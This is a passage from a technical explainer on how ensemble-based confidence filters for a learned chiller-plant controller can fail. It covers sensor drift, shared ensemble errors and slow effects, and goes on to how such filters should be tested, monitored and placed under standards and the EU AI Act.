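This design guarantees the direction of the heating effect but not its size. If the heating always runs at the same times each day, the neural network can account for most of the warming from the time of day, which leaves the heating coefficient *a* too small. All the members of an ensemble could make this error, and their estimates of the heating effect would then be similar but too low.

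The method is also harder to apply when the direction of an effect depends on conditions. In Luo and colleagues' data, running two chillers used more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kW of heat.) A rule that an extra chiller always adds power would be wrong at 800 tons.

### Sensor drift

Temperature sensors drift out of calibration, and recalibrating one changes its readings suddenly. BCOOLER handled steady errors well. In one case, it set a chiller to 47°F and still met the main pipe's 45°F limit.

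The trouble could come just after a technician fixes the sensor. Luo and colleagues show a large jump in the readings when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors, but they don't report a violation afterwards, so the following sequence is hypothetical:

1. The main pipe's sensor is accurate and the chiller's reads 2°F too high. With a setpoint of 47°F, the chiller produces water at 45°F.
2. The technician corrects the chiller's sensor, which now reads 45°F.
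3. The water is now 2°F colder than the setpoint according to this sensor, so the chiller's local loop reduces the cooling until the sensor reads 47°F.
4. The water really is at 47°F this time, which is 2°F above the limit.

The networks would still predict 45°F for this setpoint because many records support it. If their predictions had a standard deviation of 0.2°F, the safety margin would lower the setpoint only to 46.8°F, and the water would come out at that temperature.

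The uncertainty might rise if the networks take both sensors as inputs, because the two never agree in the records. But if feature selection has removed the chiller's reading, the inputs look normal.

Daily retraining could take months to correct the prediction. After one day, the model would have 288 new records and about 10,000 old ones. If the data didn't distinguish the two, the average outcome for this setpoint would rise by only about 0.06°F. With a month of old records, bringing the average within half a degree of the true value would take three months of new ones. The team could delete the old records, but that would leave little training data. If the technician recorded the size of the correction, the team could apply it to the old records instead.

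#### Which sensor is wrong

In this example, the main pipe's sensor would show the violation within minutes. The plant also automatically took control away from BCOOLER if it exceeded a limit by more than a permitted amount.

This safeguard fails if the main pipe's sensor is the faulty one. Suppose it reads 2°F too low and the chiller's sensor is accurate. A 47°F setpoint then produces 47°F water, but the main sensor reads 45°F. The model predicts the sensor's reading correctly and the plant appears to meet its limit, so neither the confidence filter nor the limit check finds a problem. Retraining doesn't help, because every new record contains the same error.

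Comparing two sensors can reveal an error, but not which sensor is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if its errors are independent of theirs. Luo and colleagues point out that even well-calibrated sensors can differ because they measure the water at slightly different places. An alarm therefore has to allow for small differences, so a small drift can go undetected.

Another option is to keep updating the model while it runs. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on simulated robots. A constant shift in one sensor reading left a robot unable to walk, but the robot recovered when the program updated its networks at every step. In a plant, this could help the controller adjust faster to a recalibrated chiller sensor. It wouldn't correct for a faulty main sensor, because the networks would be updated as if that sensor's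 readings were true.

Luo and colleagues also found sensors stuck at one value. The filter can miss this fault, as it can miss drift, because a stuck reading of 44°F looks normal. It could also miss an attack that falsified readings within their normal range.

### Effects beyond the prediction horizon

A prediction can be accurate over its whole horizon and still lead to a bad decision. BCOOLER's forecasts covered 15 minutes, but under the two-hour rule on switching chillers, stopping one could limit how the plant could run for much longer.

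Suppose a plant has two chillers that can each remove 400 tons of heat. The load is 380 tons and rising by 60 tons an hour, and the controller considers stopping one chiller. After 15 minutes the load will be 395 tons, so the networks correctly predict that the water will stay cold. Their predictions also agree closely, because the plant has often run one chiller at this load.

The load passes 400 tons after 20 minutes and reaches 500 tons after two hours. If all the extra heat goes into a loop of 50 cubic metres, the water is about 5°C warmer by the end of those two hours. More data would not have made the filter reject the action, because its uncertainty estimate covers only the first 15 minutes. An engineer who compared the predictions with readings 15 minutes later would also find nothing wrong. To catch this kind of error, a check has to cover the whole period the action is in effect.

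The BCOOLER team wrote chiller rules by hand to avoid this kind of problem, but did not report it as a failure that had occurred. The team also did not alter the order in which the chillers take turns, because it can change only every few weeks.

Hand-written rules for one slow decision do not cover other slow effects. For example, a controller may save power in the morning by letting the building warm up slightly, which leaves more heat to remove during the afternoon peak. The morning forecast does not show this extra heat.

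#### Predicting further ahead

A designer could train the model on outcomes two hours after each decision. Each outcome would then depend on 24 decisions made five minutes apart, so the effect of the first would be harder to separate from the rest. The program could instead make a series of short predictions, each starting from the previous one, but errors can build up.

The uncertainty estimate doesn't always grow with these errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. It ran 50-step chains of predictions on four simulated tasks and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks. When a chain started in an unfamiliar state, the predictions tended to drift towards familiar ones. The networks then agreed more, even though the predictions no longer matched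 the simulator. Some of these chains also predicted rewards that were too high.

By contrast, when an ordinary ensemble predicted a robot's physical state directly, its predictions became unstable as the chain went on, and its uncertainty rose. Berger and colleagues caution that their comparison of the two patterns is qualitative. BCOOLER predicts sensor readings directly, so it is closer to the safer kind. A controller that first compressed thousands of sensor readings into a small internal state might have the same problem as the image models.

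### Missing and wrongly written constraints

An uncertainty estimate covers only the quantities that the model predicts. If BCOOLER's plant had an unwritten limit in addition to its 24 written ones, the filter would not check it.

Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to list every such situation in advance. Most of the problems they report were overly strict constraints, which engineers tend to discover quickly.

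Missing constraints are harder to find. Suppose the rule-based program always keeps both condenser pumps running in freezing weather so that an outdoor pipe doesn't ice up. Nobody has written this down because the program does it automatically. The learned controller stops one pump, correctly predicting the energy saving and staying within all 24 of its limits, and the pipe freezes overnight.

Comparing the two controllers' decisions helped the BCOOLER team find over-strict constraints, and it could also help here. Engineers could list the learned controller's actions that the conventional program never takes, then ask the operators whether there is a reason to avoid them. Most of these actions would probably be harmless, since BCOOLER saves energy by doing things differently.

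#### Wrong units and complicated limits

The BCOOLER team also found sensors that used different units from the constraints. They don't say which units these were or whether the mismatch ever affected the plant. The consequences depend on the direction of the mistake:

- If the limit is 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) appears to be far below the limit, and the filter passes almost everything.
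- If the limit is 7°C but the sensor reports Fahrenheit, water at 45°F appears to be far above it, and the filter rejects everything.

Engineers would find the second mistake on the first day, but the first mistake could go unnoticed until something overheated. The networks could be accurate and agree fully the whole time.

One of BCOOLER's temperature limits depended on six other values through nested minimums and maximums. Some were measurements, and others were settings that managers could change. An error in one branch of such a formula might have no effect until the weather is unusually hot or cold.

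The building management system's safety checks give some protection because they don't rely on the learned controller's list. But engineers designed them around the conventional program, so they may leave out the same unwritten rule about the pipe. An independent freeze alarm would warn of a freezing pipe, but only if someone had anticipated that risk and installed one.

### Hidden changes in the equipment

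The plant can change while its sensor readings stay the same. Minerals, biofilms, dirt and corrosion build up in a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and reduce the chiller's capacity and efficiency. Luo and colleagues note that cleaning the exchangers raises efficiency immediately. If none of the controller's inputs measures this fouling, the same readings and settings can lead to different results.

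For example, fouling may reduce a chiller's cooling capacity from 400 tons to 340. The networks were trained on many records of the chiller handling 380 tons, so they all predict that it can do so again. If the fouling built up over a mild winter and spring, the newer records contain no loads high enough to reveal the lower capacity. The error then appears on the first hot day, when the plant most needs the cooling.

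A Gaussian process or a novelty score would also miss this, because the inputs closely match past records. The model's errors are a better clue. Random errors should average out to about zero, so if the plant uses more power than predicted week after week, something has probably changed. Engineers can also measure the temperature difference between the refrigerant and the water, which usually grows as a heat exchanger fouls. Other kinds of wear, such as a valve that no longer closes fully, would need different measurements.

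Software updates can also change how the plant responds to an action. During the BCOOLER trials, engineers several times updated the program that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands. After such an update, an action the controller had taken before could have a different effect. Logging the software version with each record would let the team separate old data from new, but they would still have to run the new version to learn what it does.

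### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Evidence that ensemble members can be wrong together goes back several years. Ghasemipour and colleagues had shown by 2022 that a shared training target could turn a penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. Vakalis also cites Ovadia and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that uncertainty estimates became less reliable under distribution shift, and Lu and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that penalties based on disagreement did not consistently track the model's true errors.

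BCOOLER avoids that flaw, but its networks can still share errors because they learn from the same records. The error of network m is

b(x) + dₘ(x),

where b is the part that all the networks share and dₘ is that network's own deviation. The ensemble's standard deviation measures only the spread of dₘ. If the deviations are independent with variance v, the average of M networks has an expected squared error of

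b² + v/M.

If the networks share an error of 3°F and their individual deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2°F, the filter would use an uncertainty of about 0.2°F, although the prediction is off by 3°F. Increasing the ensemble from ten networks to 100 would make the estimate of 0.2°F more precise but would not reduce the 3°F error.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this problem with an artificial curve. The networks failed to learn the shape of a steep part of the curve that had almost no noise, but they mostly made the same mistake, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

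The researchers also compared an ensemble of ten networks with models trained on 20 separately generated datasets, using ten random starts for each. The ensemble captured how predictions varied with the random start, but not how they varied with the data. Training each network on a random resample of the records, as in Evans and colleagues' patent, still underestimated the total variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds, checking separately for systematic errors and using several methods together.

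*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained several kinds of model, including an ensemble, on one side of a range of inputs and tested them on the other. The ensemble tracked changes in uncertainty better than all but one of the other methods, but it was overconfident at the border of the training data. An energy-saving controller may often operate near that border, because settings that use less energy are likely to lie just beyond past practice. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, warns that ensembles with highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when the members' shared prediction is inaccurate.

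Vakalis measured how well disagreement ranked predictions by their true error. For five models that differed only in their random initialisation, the rank correlation was 0.68 on behaviour like that in the training data, but 0.03 on random behaviour, which is no better than chance. Disagreement did give useful rankings for two other types of model, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 in tests that included unfamiliar conditions.

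*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) also found that disagreement tracked error well in a published ensemble that predicts a robot's motion. The correlation was 0.995 after allowing for the robot's commanded speed and the difficulty of each of the ten test runs. A follow-up with newly trained ensembles had too little data to confirm the result.

A high correlation like this helps a controller that only ranks candidates, but BCOOLER's safety margin also requires σ to be the right size. If every σ were a tenth of its correct value, the ranking would be perfect but the margin would be far too small.

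None of these tests used a working plant. The closest case is the simulated office of Ding and colleagues, where ensemble disagreement failed to flag most of the large errors in one test. The results support using disagreement near the training data, but they give much less reason to trust close agreement about an action far from the plant's past operation.

#### Checking the distance from past data

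Agreement between models can't reveal an error they share, so a plant also needs to check the records directly. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replayed a year of records with slightly different supply temperatures and flow rates. It then checked whether four quantities, including the supply temperature and the heat removed, stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data.

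Checking each quantity separately misses unusual combinations. Suppose the records include supply water at 50°F on cool days and loads of 800 tons on hot days, but never both together. A proposal to supply 50°F water at 800 tons would still pass both range checks. A density score can catch the combination, but it needs far more data when there are many inputs.

Hard limits on the equipment can also stop a setting from leaving its permitted range, whatever the networks predict. If the harm comes from a combination of settings that are each permitted, the limits act only once the sensors show a problem, which may be too late for the fallback to recover the plant.

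### Needless rejection

The opposite error is rejecting an action that would have been fine. CLUE could have made this error in Tucson, where it raised many false alarms.

#### Harmless noise

A noisy sensor can make an action look dangerous even if the water temperature is steady, because BCOOLER predicts peak readings. With three readings per 15-minute period and random sensor noise of 1°F, the highest reading is on average 0.85°F above the true temperature. If the water is at 44.5°F, the model learns to predict a peak of about 45.35°F, and BCOOLER rejects the action because that prediction exceeds the 45°F limit.

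The plant can average several readings before comparing them with the limit, or install a better sensor. Averaging also hides real short peaks, so it suits a temperature that changes slowly better than a pressure that can damage a pipe within seconds.

Jiménez and colleagues explain that when a network is trained to predict a variance, that variance tends to include the network's own systematic errors as well as the randomness in the data. If the plant varies by 0.3°F and the network is consistently 2°F off in some region, the learned standard deviation is √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.0°F.

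A filter that adds the predicted variance to its safety margin would reject many actions whose effects are quite predictable. The engineers might conclude that the plant is erratic and accept the lost savings, when a better model would solve the problem. Leaving the variance out of the filter would be risky, because in this case it is the only sign of a large error.

#### Harmless novelty

An unfamiliar action isn't necessarily unsafe or wrongly predicted. Zhang's simple novelty detectors were barely able to rank unfamiliar days by harm, and Vakalis found a similar weakness in ranking prediction errors. In two types of model, distance from the training data had correlations of 0.52 and 0.14 with error, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for disagreement. A score that weighted both measures equally did slightly worse than disagreement alone, although the same combination had helped a little in the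 models used to design it.

In the turbulence tests, several methods made their largest errors at points that were not the furthest from the training data. A distance threshold strict enough to reject those points would also reject some more distant points where the predictions were better.

A range check also flags more ordinary situations as the number of inputs grows. If it accepts only values between the 1st and 99th percentiles, it flags 2% of ordinary values for each input by design. If the inputs were independent, it would flag about 8% of ordinary situations with four inputs and about 71% with BCOOLER's 62. Real inputs are correlated, so the share would be lower, but a filter that rejected an action for any single unusual value could still hand over to the fallback on most days.

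Recalibration can cause this error as well as the overheating described earlier. If a technician corrects the outdoor temperature sensor by 3°F, a whole summer of readings may look new, even though the weather and the plant haven't changed. Correcting the old records by the same amount would solve the problem.

Engineers can also remove inputs that don't affect the outcome. A sensor in an empty wing of the building then can't trigger a rejection, but the filter will also miss the change if someone moves servers there. Alternatively, engineers can reject an action only when it is both unfamiliar and one the networks disagree about. That would let more harmless actions through, but also any unfamiliar action that all the networks misjudge in the same way.

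## Testing the filter before and after it controls a plant

A test of a confidence filter has to look for harmful actions that it accepts and harmless actions that it rejects. Engineers can find many of both before the learned controller operates any equipment. A sensible order starts with the cheapest and least risky tests:

1. Replay the plant's past records through the filter.
2. Change one action at a time and check the predicted effect.
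3. Inject faults, such as false sensor readings.
4. Let the controller make live proposals that the plant doesn't carry out.
5. Give it control of part of the plant, or for part of the time.
6. Keep monitoring it for as long as it runs.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar progression, in which operators start on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems with real control hardware, and only then test in production. The early tests can be crude, since their main advantage is that engineers can repeat them quickly.

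### Replay on logged data

For a replay, engineers train the model on records up to a certain date and then step through the later records in order. At each step, they run the filter on the action the plant took and check the log for what happened next. They count the violations after actions the filter would have accepted, and the uneventful outcomes after actions it would have rejected. Splitting the records at random instead of by date would make the test too easy, because the model could be trained on readings from 14:00 and 14:10 and then tested on the one from 14:05.

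The log contains outcomes only for actions that were carried out in the plant. Luo and colleagues warn that a model can predict the results of the rule-based controller's actions well and still predict the results of BCOOLER's actions poorly. A filter that fails a replay of the log isn't ready for a plant, but passing doesn't show that it is ready, because the replay may have included only familiar actions.

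### Sensitivity tests

BCOOLER has to compare different actions in the same conditions. Its developers' early models ignored the proposed action and still predicted past records well, because most settings in those records hardly changed. The error score therefore barely tested the models' ability to compare actions, and more test records from the same controller would not have helped, so the developers needed a different test.

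The team's sensitivity tests compare the predicted effect of a change with the effect that engineers expect:

1. The engineers work out what a change should do. Cooling experts knew, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To estimate how much, the team compared past records with similar loads and outdoor wet-bulb temperatures between 55°F and 60°F. (Wet-bulb temperature takes account of humidity.)
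2. They select a past record, change one setting and keep every other input fixed. In one test, the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F, and the model predicted how energy use would change if the setpoint rose or fell by 0.5°F.
3. They compare the predicted change with the expected one.
4. They repeat this for other records and other relationships, and average the errors into one score.

The team identified a few dozen relationships and eventually generated so many tests automatically that nobody could inspect them all. The combined score is

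average over relationships r of [average over records of |predicted change − expected change| / normᵣ].

The divisor normᵣ puts kilowatts, degrees and flow rates on a common scale. For most relationships, it is the standard deviation of the trend in the plant's data. For energy use, the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation came from the weather. A lower score is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

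Suppose that raising a chiller's setpoint should save 6 kW, and a model predicts savings of 5 kW and 3 kW in two records. The average error is 2 kW, or 0.2 when divided by a norm of 10 kW. Raising the pump's flow setpoint by 200 gallons per minute should raise the measured flow by 200, but the model predicts increases of 190 and 150. The average error is 30, or 0.3 when divided by a norm of 100. The model's overall score is the average of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.25. A model that ignored both setpoints would predict no change and score 1.3.

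Because the score is an average, it can be low even when one error is serious. If 29 relationships have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 2, the score is only 0.16, although the model may badly misjudge the number of pumps to run. A plant should also set a maximum error for each relationship. The expected effects can be wrong too, since some come from the same repetitive records as the model, and the test omits any relationship that no engineer thought of.

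BCOOLER's score measures the accuracy of the predicted effects but not of the uncertainty that the filter depends on. Engineers could extend the method by moving one setting in steps from a value with many records to one that the plant has never used. The standard deviation should generally rise along the way. If it stays at 0.2°F throughout, the filter probably can't distinguish familiar settings from untried ones.

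### Injected faults

Past records seldom contain every fault that could confuse a controller, so engineers deliberately introduce others. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes altering individual weights in a neural network to imitate failing hardware. It also recommends measuring the share of failures that lead to safe behaviour.

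For a cooling plant, the tests could include these faults:

| Injected fault | Response to look for |
|---|---|
| A chiller's sensor reads 2°F too high | A comparison with the main pipe's sensor raises an alarm |
| A sensor stops reporting for five minutes, then for an hour | The controller bridges the short gap and hands over during the long one |
| Two constraints on actions contradict each other | No candidates remain, and the fallback controller takes over |
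| One of ten networks predicts water 10°F too cold | The uncertainty rises and the filter becomes stricter |
| The link to the cloud fails | The local controller notices the missing signal and starts the fallback |

BCOOLER filled short gaps in the data with readings from a look-back period that engineers could adjust, so a test should include gaps just shorter and just longer than that period.

The faulty network is a good test of the safety margin rule. If the other nine networks agree, one prediction that is 10°F too low pulls the mean down by 1°F but raises the standard deviation to 3°F. With α = 1, the margin rule becomes 2°F stricter, so this fault wastes energy rather than reducing safety. If all ten networks have the same error, the standard deviation stays at zero and the rule becomes 10°F too lenient.

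The confidence filter can't catch everything in the table, so engineers should write down beforehand which safeguard should respond to each entry. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up tests that don't depend on the plant's physics. They are enough to check that a lost signal triggers a handover. Engineers need a realistic simulator or the plant itself to test whether the fallback can then cool the water in time.

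### Operation without control authority

Next, the controller runs on live data while the conventional program keeps control. BCOOLER's design made this simple because the recommendations it sent to the plant had no effect until an operator switched on AI control.

During this stage, engineers can check whether each decision arrives in time, how often readings are missing, and how many candidates pass the filter. They can also test the model's uncertainty estimates live by having it predict the results of the conventional program's actions. Operators can check the proposals for anything that breaks an unwritten rule.

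While the conventional program runs the plant, the results of the learned controller's proposals remain unknown. The rejection rate may also be misleadingly low, because the conventional program keeps the plant in familiar conditions. Once the learned controller starts choosing colder condenser water or different pump speeds, the plant may reach states in which the networks disagree more.

### Limited control and live trials

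A plant can at first limit the learned controller to a few machines, as Zhan and colleagues did, to a narrow range of settings, or to the hours when an operator is present. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI unless a person takes part in the decisions.

In the live trials where BCOOLER saved energy, learned and rule-based control ran on alternating days. Luo and colleagues chose this design because weather and cooling demand both affect energy use. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller runs on each day of the week once every two weeks.

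The team discarded the first two hours after each handover. It then sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time spent in it.

An invented example shows why the bands matter. In mild weather, the rule-based controller uses 300 kW and the learned one uses 255 kW, a saving of 15%. In hot weather, they use 600 kW and 570 kW, a saving of 5%. By chance, 80% of the learned controller's hours are mild, compared with 60% of the rule-based controller's. The overall averages are then 420 kW for the rule-based controller and 318 kW for the learned one, an apparent saving of 24%. Averaging the percentage savings in the two bands, weighted by the total time in each, gives 12%.

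Discarding the hours after a handover makes sense when measuring energy use but not when measuring safety, because the handover itself can cause a violation. A test of the filter should count violations in those hours too, and record which controller chose the action that led to each one.

The trials were too short to show what each safeguard contributed. Luo and colleagues list eight, including the sensitivity tests, data cleaning and hand-written chiller rules. Testing each separately for three months would take two years, during which the equipment would also change.

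Some of this information is available without another trial, because the program can record at every step which action it would have chosen without the safety margin. If the margin changed the choice at 4% of steps, it can't have directly prevented violations at the other 96%. The log would not show how many of the rejected actions would have caused a violation.

### How long a test has to run

A month without violations is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each decision causes a violation with probability p, the chance of n independent decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence means that this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.001:

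0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

For a small rate p, the test needs about 3/p independent decisions, or 3,000 when p is 0.001. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in about 10 days, but they are not independent. If only one decision every two hours counts as independent, the test takes 250 days.

| One independent decision per | Violation-free time to rule out a rate above 0.5% | To rule out a rate above 0.1% |
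|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 2 days | 10 days |
| Two hours | 50 days | 250 days |
| Day | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |

The last row may be realistic for violations that depend mainly on the weather, since a heatwave can affect every decision for days.

Allowing one violation lengthens the test to about 4,700 independent decisions, or 395 days at one decision every two hours. The engineers have to choose the length in advance. If they plan for 3,000 decisions and extend the test to 4,700 only when a violation occurs, the filter gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

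Even a violation rate of 0.1% may be too high. At 288 decisions a day, it would mean about one violation every three and a half days if violations occurred at random. Showing that a plant averages fewer than one independent violation a year would take three years of operation without any.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends deriving the size of a test from the target failure rate and confidence level in this way. It adds that the statistics apply only if the test conditions are similar enough to those in operation. A spring trial therefore doesn't rule out frequent violations in August, however many decisions it includes. The technical report suggests including rare events with serious effects in test data more often than they occur in practice. An engineer could replay or simulate 100 hot afternoons with a failed chiller instead of waiting for one, but would then need to reweight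 the resulting failure rate before treating it as the rate in normal operation.

### What to monitor

Once the controller is in regular use, four measures cover most of the ways in which the filter can get worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Share of candidates that the filter removes, and share of steps at which it removes the action that would otherwise have won | A rise may come from unfamiliar weather or a faulty sensor; a fall may mean that the networks no longer respond to the action |
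| Violations among accepted actions | Share of accepted actions after which a reading passed its limit within the prediction period | The margin is too small, or the model has a shared error |
| Interval coverage by operating mode | Share of outcomes inside their stated intervals, counted separately for each mode | The model has become miscalibrated in that mode |
| Fallback time | Share of hours under the fallback controller, with the reason for each handover | The filter is too strict, or the plant has changed |

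Separate coverage figures for each mode matter in plants like BCOOLER's, which can run their chillers or, in cold weather, cool the water without the compressors. Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in the less-used mode.

Because errors persist over time, coverage measured over a single day is mostly noise. With one independent outcome every two hours, two weeks of data reduce the standard error to 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall in coverage from 95% to 85%. Violations and sudden jumps in the rejection rate need a response much sooner.

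The rejection rate is also easy to misread. CISA asks operators to know how many false alarms and missed failures to expect, and to compare false alarms with the base rate of true alarms. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and a filter rejects 90% of those along with 5% of the harmless ones, only about 15% of its rejections, or eight in every 50, will be of harmful actions.

Engineers need complete logs to investigate any of these changes. CISA recommends recording the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody mistakes its commands for those of an operator or another machine. For a confidence filter, each entry should also include the uncertainty, the threshold and the model version.

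### Changes that require recalibration

Engineers need to recalibrate the filter whenever a change could alter the relation between its uncertainty estimate and the actual errors. In a cooling plant, the main ones are:

- **A retrained model:** repeat the sensitivity tests, check coverage on held-out records and recalculate any threshold that depends on the model's own uncertainty scale.
- **A recalibrated or replaced sensor:** correct the old records where possible, then check the predictions that use them.
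- **A cleaned heat exchanger or a repaired machine:** widen the margins until new records show how the equipment now performs.
- **New command software:** repeat the fault tests, and check that each action still produces the intended commands.
- **A new value of α, new limits or a wider range of settings:** check coverage among the actions that the controller now chooses.
- **A new operating mode or season:** return to limited control until the plant has enough records.

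A plant that retrains its model daily, like BCOOLER's, should keep the previous model whenever the new one fails the first of these checks. With daily retraining, a 250-day test would cover 250 models, so its result would describe the whole routine of retraining and checking, not the last day's model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that continuous improvement can undermine verification because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

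### Standards and official guidance

Current official guidance is more specific about fallback than about confidence. CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They also ask operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to include its failures in existing safety and incident procedures. The principles, published in December 2025, are voluntary and don't require a confidence estimate for each action. A plant could follow them with a confidence filter, or with a simpler rule that switches controllers after repeated poor results.

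ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that a network's confidence needs careful calibration before anyone treats it as a probability, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It also describes a conventional back-up controller and a monitor that determines when to switch. If the monitor uses AI, engineers have to consider how independent it is of the main system. An ensemble's disagreement would be hard to defend as an independent monitor, because it comes from the same networks that predict the action's effects.

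The technical report offers methods rather than requirements, but a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will cover using conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to give examples, was at the committee-draft stage when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

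#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk systems in critical infrastructure are those intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

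The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Many energy-saving controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and lists performance optimization as a non-safety function. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude functions that only optimize infrastructure. But PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the political agreement behind the amendment, says the exemption applies only if a failure of the optimizing function does not create a health or safety risk.

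A program that lowers an office building's cooling bill is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk. The classification is less clear for a controller that cuts costs in an electricity network, where a bad action could overload a line. If the stated purpose of a confidence filter in such a network is to prevent harm to people or equipment, the filter might qualify as a safety component even when the optimizer it checks does not.
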